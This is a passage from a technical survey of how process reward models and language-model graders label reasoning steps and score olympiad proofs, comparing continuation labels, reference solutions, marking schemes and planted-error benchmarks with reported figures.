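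The accuracy figures themselves are now outdated. *ScalePRM* lists OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, at 90% on the same 500 problems with a single attempt per problem.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels cost too much for most research groups. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with an automatic estimate. It cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how often the final answer matches the reference answer. A step counts as good if the model can still get the right answer from it.

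Suppose the model writes eight continuations after step 3 and eight more after step 4.

| Cut after | Right answers | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Step 3 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 4 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and its fall from 0.75 to 0.125 suggests that something went wrong in step 4. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, so both steps get a hard label of 1. Wang, Li and colleagues trained on hard labels because they were easier to fit into an ordinary training pipeline, and found that the choice made little difference to the quality of the PRM.

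They used the method to label about 440,000 solutions. Given 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, their PRM picked a right answer on 44.5% of MATH500, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. The lead was smaller with solutions from DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, where the PRM scored 47.0%, the ORM 45.3% and majority voting 45.4%.

The PRM even beat one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data, drawn from the same kind of model that wrote the test solutions, whereas the mistakes labeled in PRM800K were GPT-4's. Because the datasets differ in these ways, the result is weak evidence that automatic labels are as good as human ones.

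They also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations per step, 86% of the hard labels were right, but accuracy fell when they sampled more. If each continuation from a bad step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. Extra sampling therefore makes a bad step more likely to get a good hard label, though it also makes soft labels more precise.

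### When a later step repairs an error

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the definition is flawed because continuations measure what a model can do after a step, not whether the step is correct. A model may notice a mistake and correct it, so the bad step gets a good label. It may also fail after a sound step, which then gets a bad label.

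In their examples, a PRM trained on continuation labels inherits these mistakes. It gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as a prime number, although 481 is 13 × 37. In another solution, it gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion from base 3.

Sampling from a better model does not solve the problem. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. Labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.70, while those from a 32-billion-parameter general model scored 0.55. When a model is better at recovering from mistakes, its success is weaker evidence that the step it started from was correct.

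Their remedy has two stages. In the first, a language model checks whether each successful continuation corrected the step being graded. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. Suppose the one success after step 4 in the example above began by correcting step 4. The count would drop from 1 of 8 to 0 of 8, and the hard label would change from good to bad.

This filter cannot fix wrong labels on sound steps, so the second stage uses the PRM's own scores to revise its training data. After an initial round of training, the PRM scores every step again. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. For instance, a step with label 0 and score 0.9 gets the new label 0.9. Xie and colleagues repeat this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

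The table shows the effect on a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The last column is the PRM's average accuracy on four mathematics tests when it picks one of eight solutions.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hard labels from continuations | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing repaired continuations | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After three rounds of revision | 57.4 | 75.9% |

(The paper's separate accuracies for flawed and sound solutions imply about 47 in the middle row, which leaves the order unchanged.)

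The gain in locating errors is large, but the gain in selecting responses looks smaller next to simple baselines. The policy scored 72.7% with a single response and no selection, so selecting with the PRM trained on noisy labels lowered the score. Majority voting scored 75.8%, practically the same as the final PRM.

The second stage also rests on a doubtful assumption. Xie and colleagues say that few labels are wrong after filtering, so a strong disagreement usually means the label is wrong. In their own test against human labels, however, filtering raised accuracy only from 66.5% to 69.3% for the model that produced their training data. The revision evidently worked, but they haven't fully explained why.

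### Comparing steps with a reference solution

Many training problems come with a worked solution, but the continuation method uses only its last line. *SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, gives a language model the whole reference solution along with the problem and the response, and the model labels all the steps in one pass. For each step, it identifies the relevant parts of the reference, explains its judgement, and then gives a label.

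The steps in a response often do not match the reference steps one to one. In the circle problem, the reference computes πr² = π × 2² = 4π in a single line, but a response might first state that r² is 4 and then that the area is 4π. To judge the second statement, the grader has to compare both statements together with that one line. About 20% of the steps that Rizvi and colleagues labelled by hand needed this kind of match. Earlier methods that paired each step with a single reference step handled such cases badly.

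The single pass used 2.3 times fewer tokens and took 2.6 times less time than continuations. Its labels were about as accurate on MATH (76.2%, compared with 76.4% for continuations), although this test covered only 56 solutions.

However, the two methods make different mistakes. On steps that matched one part of the reference, SPARE caught 70% of the wrong steps and accepted 84% of the right ones. The corresponding figures for continuations were 85% and 67%. Here continuation labels erred mainly by rejecting good steps, the opposite of the repair problem. This is probably because the sampling model, Llama 3 8B, solved only about a fifth of the MATH problems and so often failed after a sound step.

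PRMs trained on SPARE's labels gave small improvements. When 20 solutions to each MATH500 problem were put to a weighted vote, accuracy was 24.1% with the PRM's weights and 23.8% with an ORM's. With 256 solutions, the PRM reached 32.4% and the ORM 31.2%. The largest gain from picking the top-ranked solution was two points, on a spatial reasoning test.

The same PRMs were poor at locating errors. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the Llama version accepted 91.6% of the sound solutions but found only 6.1% of the errors, for an F1 of 11.4. A version built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.1, while a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on human labels scored 62.6. The PRM trained on human labels was larger and had about six times as many training examples, so the human labels may account for only part of the gap.

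### Checking each step many times

A strong model can also judge every step without an answer or solution to compare with. *ScalePRM* does this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which checks each solution 16 times. Each step is labeled by majority vote, so if the model judges step 4 incorrect in 11 of the 16 checks, the step is labeled incorrect. The method then keeps one written check that agrees with the majority on every step and uses it as a training example for a 14-billion-parameter PRM. Labeling about 64,000 solutions this way takes around a million checks.

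The PRM's F1 on ProcessBench depended on how its training labels were made:

| Labelling method | F1 |
|---|---:|
| One check, no answer | 63.9 |
| Labeller given the reference answer | 66.4 |
| Majority over 16 checks, no answer | 67.5 |

*ScalePRM* presents this as evidence that extra checking can replace a reference answer. It suggests that the reference answer "anchors" the labeller, which then approves flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and rejects sound steps when it is wrong. That could happen, but the table does not show that the reference answer made the labels worse. The labels made with it apparently came from one check per solution, and they were better than those from one check without it.

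The paper's own annotations do not settle the matter either. On 788 steps, its researchers agreed with the majority labels 89% of the time and with single checks 76% of the time, but they do not report their agreement with labels made using the reference answer. A fairer test would include the answer in all 16 checks. The experiment also used only a final answer as the reference, so it did not test the effect of a full worked solution.

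The labeller was larger than the PRM, so some of the PRM's ability could have come from a stronger model. *ScalePRM* tested this with a 14-billion-parameter labeller, and repeated checking still raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1.

### Learning step scores from final answers alone

A PRM can also be trained without step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a solution is sound only if every step is. The model predicts, at each point in a solution, the probability that an error has already occurred. It then combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution, and training compares that prediction with whether the final answer was wrong.

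The obvious way to combine them is to take the highest. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the model learned to judge only the end of the solution, where all the information is available, and gave trivial scores everywhere else. They therefore use a weighted average in which higher probabilities get more weight:

weight of p = exp(p/α) ÷ the sum of exp(p/α) over all the steps

Suppose the error probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. With α = 1, the first two steps each get about 17% of the weight and the last two each get about 33%, so the prediction for the whole solution is 0.57. With α = 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the last two and the prediction is 0.80, the same as the maximum. A larger α gives every step some influence on training, but it also pushes up the error probabilities of the sound steps at the start of a wrong solution.

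With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best competing method trained on the same solutions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it reached 37.6, compared with 30.9. However, Jia and colleagues chose α by trying 20 values on the MATH part of ProcessBench. Without that part, the 7-billion-parameter model's lead shrinks to about one point, and the model scores lower than the competing method on both olympiad sets.

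Lucky guesses are a particular problem here, because training treats every step as sound when the final answer is right. Jia and colleagues tested this by merging the human step labels in PRM800K into one label per solution, based on whether the reasoning was sound rather than whether the answer was right. With these cleaner labels and a retuned α, their method performed almost as well as a PRM trained on every step label. Its weakness may therefore come more from misleading solution labels than from not knowing where the errors are.

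### Building solutions with a known error

In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) insert errors deliberately, whereas the methods above have to find errors in solutions that a model wrote. They generate a chain of logical deductions and use a symbolic prover to confirm each step. Then they corrupt one step, check that it no longer follows from the earlier steps, and recompute the later steps as if it were true. Finally, a language model rewrites the original and corrupted chains as ordinary prose.

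One possible corruption is to use a rule backwards. Given the rule "if the alarm rings, the door locks" and the fact that the door is locked, the corrupted step concludes that the alarm rang. Every later step follows from that conclusion, so the solution reads coherently and contains exactly one error, at a known step.

PRMs trained on this data became better at choosing among eight solutions to logic problems. Average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% for a Qwen model. A Qwen PRM adapted to mathematics reached 61.0%, so training on constructed errors is not the only way to get a gain of about that size. The improvement carried over only weakly to mathematics. With 20,000 constructed examples, the Llama model's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to only 19.2.

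Chi and Wang also used 100 of their solutions to test general-purpose models. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of individual steps correctly and found the first error in 82.5% of solutions. GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5%. Finding the first error is harder because wrongly flagging any earlier step makes the answer incorrect.

### How good are the best step graders?

The table lists average ProcessBench scores from these papers. The graders differ in size and training data, so the scores compare complete systems rather than labelling methods.

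| Grader | Where its step labels came from | F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations, with filtering | 73.5 |
| *ScalePRM*, 14B | Majority over 16 checks | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | None (prompted to find errors) | 61.9 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7B | Continuations, corrected and revised | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 56.5 |
| Jia and colleagues, 7B | None (final answers only) | 40.2 |
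| Wang, Li and colleagues, 7B | Continuations | 31.5 |

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, which appeared in September 2026, also found the top Qwen model to be the strongest in its comparison, even though the model was about 20 months old by then. The Qwen model was trained on 1.5 million samples, about twelve times as many as Xie and colleagues used. These comparisons leave out the large reasoning models of 2026, so 73.5 may not be the limit of what current systems can do.

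A better score for locating errors also does not guarantee better selection. The top model leads the PRM of Xie and colleagues by 16 points on ProcessBench, but in their best-of-8 test the two scored almost the same, at 76.1% and 75.9%. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 81.8% of the problems, so both models could have chosen better. To choose well, a PRM only has to rank a solution with a right answer first, which it can do without locating the exact errors in the others.

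## Does a full reference solution make a grader more accurate?

To measure what a reference solution adds, researchers have to give the same grader the same responses with and without it. Ma and colleagues did this for olympiad proofs in October 2025. They took 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025 and had three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each write a proof for every problem. Experts scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7, the usual olympiad scale. Even the strongest model scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. When two experts scored the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

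### One proof, four contexts

Six language models graded these proofs, which form a dataset called ProofBench. Each model graded them with no extra context, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme, and with both.

Two numbers summarise how well a grader did. The *error* is the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score. The *bias* is the average of the grader's score minus the experts' score, so a positive bias means that the grader is too generous on average. Suppose the experts give three proofs 0, 2 and 7, and the grader gives them 3, 3 and 6. The differences are +3, +1 and −1, so the error is (3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 1.67, and the bias is (3 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3, or +1.

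| Context | o3 error | o3 bias | DeepSeek-R1 error | DeepSeek-R1 bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.680 | +0.924 | 2.842 | +2.581 |
| Reference solution | 1.330 | +0.478 | 2.736 | +2.450 |
| Marking scheme | 1.069 | −0.381 | 1.298 | +0.422 |
| Both | 0.964 | −0.008 | 1.357 | +0.732 |

The reference solution alone reduced o3's error by 21%, but DeepSeek-R1's by 4%. The other four graders' errors fell by between 9% and 21%. The reference helped DeepSeek-R1 rank the three proofs of each problem in an order closer to the experts', but its scores were still about two and a half points too high.

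A marking scheme alone helped every grader much more, reducing the error by 36% to 54%. This is a little surprising, because Gemini 2.5 Pro derived the schemes from the reference solutions, but a grader with only the solution has to determine how much each part is worth.

Giving a grader both the reference solution and the marking scheme worked best only for o3. The other five had a lower error with the scheme alone, although the difference was too small to mean much for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. All six graders gave scores that were 0.3 to 0.8 points higher on average when the reference was added to the scheme. o3 had been too strict with the scheme alone, so the increase brought its bias to almost exactly zero. Four of the others were already too generous and became more so. o3 may therefore have benefited from having both partly because it started out too strict.

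### Less credit for bad proofs

Most of these proofs deserve few points, so a generous grader errs mainly by giving flawed proofs too much credit. It does this less as its upward bias falls.

Ma and colleagues checked this by comparing o3 without context to o3 with both kinds of context. On proofs worth 0 to 2 points, the grader without context scored 1.7 points too high on average. On good proofs, worth 5 to 7, the grader with context scored 0.8 points higher than the one without. The context therefore moved the scores of good and bad proofs further apart, rather than simply making o3 stricter.

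Context lowered o3's grade for one proof of a 2022 Putnam problem from 7 points to 1. Without context, o3 called the proof "essentially correct". With context, it found that an inequality in the proof fails for some values. If 7 points count as acceptance, the first grade is a false positive, because the proof's reasoning is unsound. Ma and colleagues read the 20 cases where the two graders disagreed most, and 80% were polished proofs with a fundamental error.

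Their explanation is that a grader that cannot solve a problem also cannot tell how much progress an incomplete proof makes. Without context, o3 scored proofs 1.4 points too high on the problems it could not solve well. If the explanation is right, a reference should matter less for a model that can already solve the problem, and today's models can solve far more olympiad problems than o3 could.

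The benefit also depends on where the proofs come from. Ma and colleagues had o3 grade proofs from two much smaller models, and about 70% of those proofs deserved a zero. o3's error fell from 1.76 without context to 0.49 with both the reference solution and the grading scheme.

A grader can have a bias close to zero and still be inaccurate, because scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low. With both kinds of context, o3 was still about one point off on an average proof.

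### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

ProofGrader, the grader that Ma and colleagues recommend, runs o3 five times with the reference and the marking scheme and takes the median score. This reduces the error slightly further, to 0.926.

In a best-of-n selection test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and ProofGrader picked the one it scored highest. Experts gave the selected proofs an average of 4.14 points. Always picking the proof with the highest expert score would have averaged 4.62. A simple grader that only labels proofs "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between 2.48 and 4.62.

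Context is only part of the reason. A yes-or-no grader also does much worse because it has too few scores to rank two proofs that it accepts, or two that it rejects. Comparing graders that all use the 0–7 scale shows the effect of context more clearly. Among these, o3 did best with both kinds of context, worse with the reference alone, and worst with neither.

### The experts used the same marking schemes

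The human experts had the marking schemes too. They could depart from the schemes, for example to reward a different method, but the schemes still influenced how they divided the points. A grader with the same scheme might agree with the experts partly because the scheme gives it their conventions, such as whether a lemma is worth one point or two.

Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 new schemes for the same problems, along with the reference solution.

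| What o3 received | Error |
|---|---:|
| Reference and the experts' scheme | 0.964 |
| Reference and a new scheme by the same model | 1.156 |
| Reference and a new scheme by o3 | 1.196 |
| Reference only | 1.330 |

Adding the experts' marking scheme to the reference lowers the error by 0.366. A new scheme lowers it by only 0.174 or 0.134, between half and two-thirds less. These smaller reductions are a fairer estimate of how much a marking scheme helps a grader judge mathematics.

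The experts could also see an AI-generated judgement of each proof. This may have moved some of their scores closer to a model's, which would make every automated grader seem slightly more accurate.

### Proofs with planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test by planting errors in correct reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, rather than collecting proofs and asking experts what was wrong with them. Each error, such as a logical gap or a misapplied theorem, was meant to lower the score by a certain number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs.

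The test uses *quadratic weighted kappa*, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scores, to measure agreement. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. The two experts reached 0.76.

Each model graded the proofs with no extra context and then with both the reference solution and the marking scheme, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The table shows results for seven of the 14 graders, averaged over repeated attempts.

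| Grader | Agreement without context | Agreement with context | Bias without | Bias with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.40 | 0.63 | −1.41 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.60 | +0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.37 | 0.47 | +1.57 | +1.37 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.46 | 0.42 | −0.14 | +1.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 | 0.29 | −0.15 | +1.90 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | −1.00 | +1.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 | +1.04 | +2.91 |

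Ten of the 14 graders agreed more with the experts when they had context, and four agreed less. Even with 16 attempts per proof, no grader reached 0.70, a level that Ospanov and colleagues cite as acceptable for automated scoring in education. Without context, the best result was 0.53.

Here, context raised the scores that 13 of the 14 graders gave, whereas in ProofBench it made graders less generous. Several of the 13 ended up scoring almost two points too high, or more.

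The way the proofs were made probably explains much of this. Each flawed proof is a reference solution with a few altered passages. A careful grader can find the alterations by comparing the two texts, an advantage it would not have with an ordinary proof. A less careful grader awards nearly all the points because nearly everything matches. Ospanov and colleagues describe this second effect in the smaller models, which tended to give most of the points on each line of the marking scheme. They also found that these models often failed to follow the reference and made things up.

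Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because Kimi-K2.5 is very large. The choice of proofs clearly matters. Ospanov and colleagues ran a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on both datasets, without letting it reason first. On the proofs with planted errors, its agreement was close to zero with or without context, and context raised its bias from +0.63 to +3.23. On ProofBench, context raised its agreement from 0.47 to 0.70 and lowered its bias from +1.98 to +1.11. A policy normally writes its proofs without seeing the reference, so ProofBench is closer to how people would use a grader.

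A small amount of training can teach a weak grader to use its context better. Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter model on 200 examples, which they made by having Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in more reference solutions. On the 48 expert-graded proofs, the model's agreement with the experts when given context rose from 0.02 to 0.35, or to 0.23 when the training set excluded the test problems. Without context, its agreement hardly changed. The model seems to have learned how to compare a proof with a reference rather than how to find errors on its own.

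### Arguing for every possible grade

Asking a grader several times does not help much if it makes the same mistake each time. In one of the 48 proofs, an index is off by one, which breaks the induction. The experts gave the proof 5 points, but the model gave it 7 on every attempt because it treated the error as a typo.

Ospanov and colleagues propose a method called MABGrader for such cases. The model first writes the best defence it can of each grade from 0 to 7. It then acts as a judge and rates how convincing a defence is, on a scale from 1 to 5 that the program converts to a number between 0 and 1. Ratings vary, so a defence may need several. MABGrader decides which grade to rate next with a standard method for *multi-armed bandits*, problems in which one has to divide a limited number of tries among options of unknown value. It picks the grade g with the highest value of

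average rating of g + c × √(2 ln t ÷ N)

where t is the number of the current round, N is how often the judge has rated grade g, and c controls how much the method explores. Suppose that in round 12, with c = 0.25, grade 7 has an average rating of 0.8 from four ratings and grade 5 has 0.6 from one. The formula gives 0.8 + 0.28 = 1.08 for grade 7 and 0.6 + 0.56 = 1.16 for grade 5, so the judge looks at grade 5 again.

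With Qwen3.5-27B, MABGrader raised agreement to 0.57, from 0.30 for a majority vote over 16 attempts. Most of the gain comes from arguing for every grade, and the bandit method mainly saves work. Rating every defence five times and taking the best one gives 0.56, but needs 40 ratings, compared with MABGrader's 16 rounds. The improvement was also large for Gemini 3 Pro, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better than it did with a majority vote and ProofGrader's prompt.

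In the off-by-one example, the defences of grades 5 and 7 both got the top rating, and the program broke the tie by choosing the lower grade. That rule makes sense when most of the proofs contain a planted error, but it could be too harsh elsewhere, and Qwen's bias did swing from +1.81 to −0.98. MABGrader also needs a reference solution, because both the defences and the ratings use it.

### When a valid proof takes another route

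A marking scheme written from a reference solution can undervalue progress made by another route. The experts who reviewed the generated schemes for Ma and colleagues noticed this in a 2024 olympiad problem that asks for a bound. The official scheme gave partial credit based on the strength of the bound proved, while the generated scheme gave it for completing steps of the official solution. Someone who proved a weaker bound by another method would get points under the official scheme but possibly none under the generated one.

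Instructions can reduce the problem, but they have a drawback. Ma and colleagues told the grader in one prompt to credit equivalent steps in a different approach, and in another to penalise any departure from the scheme. The flexible prompt was better for o3, with an error of 0.964 compared with 1.095. The strict prompt was better for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini by about 0.1 points, mainly because it made them less generous. A weaker grader instructed to accept other approaches will also accept arguments that only look like another approach.

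IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad benchmarks that Luong, Hwang and colleagues published in 2025, includes a grader whose prompt Ospanov and colleagues reprint. The grader receives the problem, a reference solution, guidelines for that problem and the proof, and can give only 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. The prompt describes the reference as one valid approach, so a complete proof by another method can get full marks. But an incomplete proof gets 1 point only for progress that the guidelines mention, so good partial progress by an unexpected method gets 0.

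On the proofs with planted errors, this prompt's grades agreed less with the experts' grades than those from ProofGrader's prompt did, for all four models that Ospanov and colleagues tried. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreement for a single attempt was 0.52 with this prompt and 0.64 with ProofGrader's. But a grader that can use only four of the eight scores is bound to disagree with experts who use all of them, so the lower agreement is weak evidence about how well it recognises a sound proof.

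### Grading against the closest reference

Another way to deal with unfamiliar routes is to collect more references. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, gathered many solutions to each problem from an online forum for competition mathematics. Their grader, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout, works in five steps:

1. It sorts the reference solutions into groups that use similar ideas.
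2. It finds the group closest to the proof it has to grade.
3. It breaks that reference into its main ideas and the smaller steps under each.
4. It divides seven points among them.
5. It looks for errors in the proof, both directly and by checking for contradictions with the reference, and then awards the points.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 do not depend on the proof, so the system can do them once per problem and store the results.

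Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues tested this on 90 proofs of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists and on proofs of 2025 olympiad problems from the website MathArena. They left out most of the MathArena proofs with a score of zero because there were so many. The table again gives agreement as quadratic weighted kappa.

| What the grader uses | MathArena error | MathArena agreement | Shortlist error | Shortlist agreement |
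|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing extra | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Closest reference | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Closest reference, own marking scheme | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| The same, more points for harder ideas | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| The same, points for intermediate results | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

The reference alone accounts for only 6% of the reduction in error between the first and third rows on MathArena, and for about a third of it on the shortlist problems. The rest comes from turning the reference into a marking scheme. ProofBench shows the same pattern, but here the experts had not used the grader's schemes, so shared conventions cannot explain the pattern here.

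The last two rows show different ways of dividing the points. One gives more points to ideas that are hard to think of. The other gives points for proving certain intermediate statements, regardless of how the proof reaches them. Combining the two made the grader worse, probably because the first depends on a particular approach and the second is meant to reduce that dependence.

None of these variants tests whether it helps to pick the *closest* reference, the step the method is named for. Every variant with a reference used the closest one, so there is no comparison with a reference picked at random. The results do rule out the simpler explanation that the longer procedure does better because it uses more compute, since averaging several runs of the grader without a reference brought no consistent improvement.

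A reference solution improves the grader's accuracy mostly on partial credit. Without one, the grader almost never gave a score below 3, even to proofs that contained no progress, but it was already quite good at separating complete proofs (6 or 7 points) from the rest.

### References that mislead

Extra context can also introduce mistakes that a grader would not make without it. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs that ProofGrader's runs had scored differently from the experts. Some of the proofs it scored too high closely followed the marking scheme's layout, with the expected lemmas and a final condition, but relied on a false central claim. The model that wrote one of the proofs, for a problem from the 2025 Asian Pacific olympiad, had rewritten a key condition incorrectly, so that a whole range of values seemed to satisfy it. A grader with a marking scheme may give credit for steps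 that resemble the expected ones even when they are wrong.

ProofGrader was also too harsh about as often as it was too generous. Some of the harshness came from proofs that begin with a failed attempt and then start again correctly. The experts graded the final argument, while ProofGrader took points off for the abandoned one. ProofGrader also sometimes deducted points twice for a single error, first because the error left several items on the grading scheme incomplete and then again as a general deduction.

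Most of these systems have no defence against an error in the reference solution. The prompt for writing ProofBench's marking schemes instructs the model to treat the official solution as fully correct, the IMO-Bench prompt instructs the grader to do the same, and *RefGrader* counts a contradiction with the reference as an error in the proof. A mistake in the reference can therefore lead the grader to reject a correct proof or accept one that repeats the mistake. The risk is probably small for official olympiad solutions, which many people have read, but it should be larger for solutions from a forum or the worked solutions in large training sets. None of these experiments tested the effect of planting errors in the references.

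A grader also has to be able to use a reference, and early judges had serious trouble with this. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) trained small open models to imitate GPT-4's verdicts on which of two answers to a general question was better. It collected a reference answer for each question, following an earlier chatbot benchmark called MT-Bench. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4.

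| | Judging without references | Judging with references |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained without references | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| Trained with references | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| Trained on a mixture | 76.9% | 80.4% |

References raised a judge's agreement with GPT-4 by over four points if the judge had trained with them, but lowered agreement by almost three points if it had not. They also made the judge trained without them more likely to prefer whichever answer came first. Three existing judges, including GPT-3.5, also agreed less with GPT-4 when they had a reference. Training on a mixture of examples with and without references solved the problem, because the judge learned to use a reference when there was one and its own knowledge when there was not.

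References helped larger judges less. In the final versions, they raised agreement with GPT-4 by 3.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter judge, 1.1 points at 13 billion and 0.3 at 33 billion. This fits the idea that a reference mainly supplies knowledge the judge lacks. But the questions were general, and GPT-4 often changed its own verdict when it saw a reference, so these figures are better evidence of how judges use references than of how often judges are right.

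### When the verdict is only yes or no

Many training methods need only a decision to accept or reject, and the evidence that extra context helps with that decision is weaker. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), a separate team at NVIDIA, tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 204 proofs with expert labels. They also tested it on responses to 19 hard problems with numerical answers; half of those responses were correct, judged only by the final answer. Each verdict was the majority of five attempts.

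| Judge | Precision on proofs | Recall on proofs | Precision on final answers | Recall on final answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard prompt | 22.9% | 99.96% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Standard prompt with marking scheme | 24.5% | 99.9% | 92.3% | 77.5% |
| Stricter prompt, no marking scheme | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

With the standard prompt, the judge accepted almost every sound proof, but more than three-quarters of the proofs it accepted were flawed. The marking scheme barely changed this. Rewording the prompt helped far more, but the judge then rejected some sound proofs too.

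On the problems with a numerical answer, the marking scheme raised the judge's precision from 60% to 92%. The scheme for such a problem very likely contains the answer, so the judge can reject a wrong response by comparing two numbers. If so, most of this gain comes from checking the final answer rather than following the argument, and a short reference answer might have achieved it too.

The results may differ from ProofGrader's partly because the tasks differ. Context helps most with assigning partial credit, and this judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts. That cannot be the full explanation, because the judge had plenty of room to improve. It was also a much weaker model than o3 and may have been unable to use the scheme to find a subtle error.

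Training the judge made the picture more complicated. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on about 3,000 proofs with human labels. Including a reference proof or a marking scheme in the prompt improved its accuracy on similar proofs by two to three points, and it made little difference which of the two they used. On the harder set of 204 proofs, the judge that had trained *without* a scheme did better:

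| Scheme in training | Scheme in the test | Precision on proofs | Recall on proofs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No | No | 54.0% | 94.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 39.7% | 99.0% |
| No | Yes | 59.7% | 95.1% |

The best judge was trained without a marking scheme and given one only at test time. The same combination did worst in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The models are three generations apart and the tasks are different, but a plausible explanation is that a modern reasoning model can use a scheme without special training. A judge that always has a scheme in training may come to depend on it and learn less about finding errors on its own.

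A more recent grader has come close to human judgement on yes-or-no verdicts. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade thousands of olympiad proofs. The model received the problem, the proof and a reference solution, and was told that the proof could take a different route. It could give 7, 6 or 5 points to a proof with at most two minor defects and had to give 0 to anything else. A proof with at least 5 points counted as solved.

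A panel of International Mathematical Olympiad medalists then graded 50 of the proofs without seeing the model's scores. The panel and the model agreed on whether the proof solved the problem in 48 of the 50 cases. The panel accepted all 36 proofs that the model had accepted, plus two that it had rejected. The panel and the model gave the same score to only 30 proofs, and the model scored the other 20 lower.

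The sample is too small to rule out occasional false positives. If one in 20 accepted proofs were flawed, a sample of 36 would contain no flawed proofs about 16% of the time. The panel also had the same reference solutions as the model, so both could have overlooked the same problem in a reference. Hasan and colleagues always gave the model a reference, so the audit shows how well a strong grader can do with one, but not how many of the 48 verdicts the model would have got right without one.

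## Can checking the steps catch right answers reached by wrong reasoning?

The circle solution that used the formula for the circumference is easy to catch. Most solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning are harder to spot, and current verifiers miss a large share of them.

### How common are lucky guesses?

Wang and colleagues, who built the PRIME benchmark, collected 2,500 science and engineering questions and had several models answer them. Human annotators judged 16.98% of all responses to be lucky guesses, so the share among right answers must be higher. For example, if 80% of the responses had a right answer, about 21% of those would be lucky guesses.

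How often a right answer comes with an invalid proof depends heavily on the model. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad contestants grade the proofs behind right answers to competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 found about the same number of right answers, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

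The share of right answers reached by wrong reasoning rises with difficulty. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses artificial school arithmetic problems, in which a program can check every step. Among right answers, 0.5% had an invalid derivation on problems that take 15 operations, 7.5% on those that take 20, and 31.6% on those that take 23. Doubling the length of training did not help.

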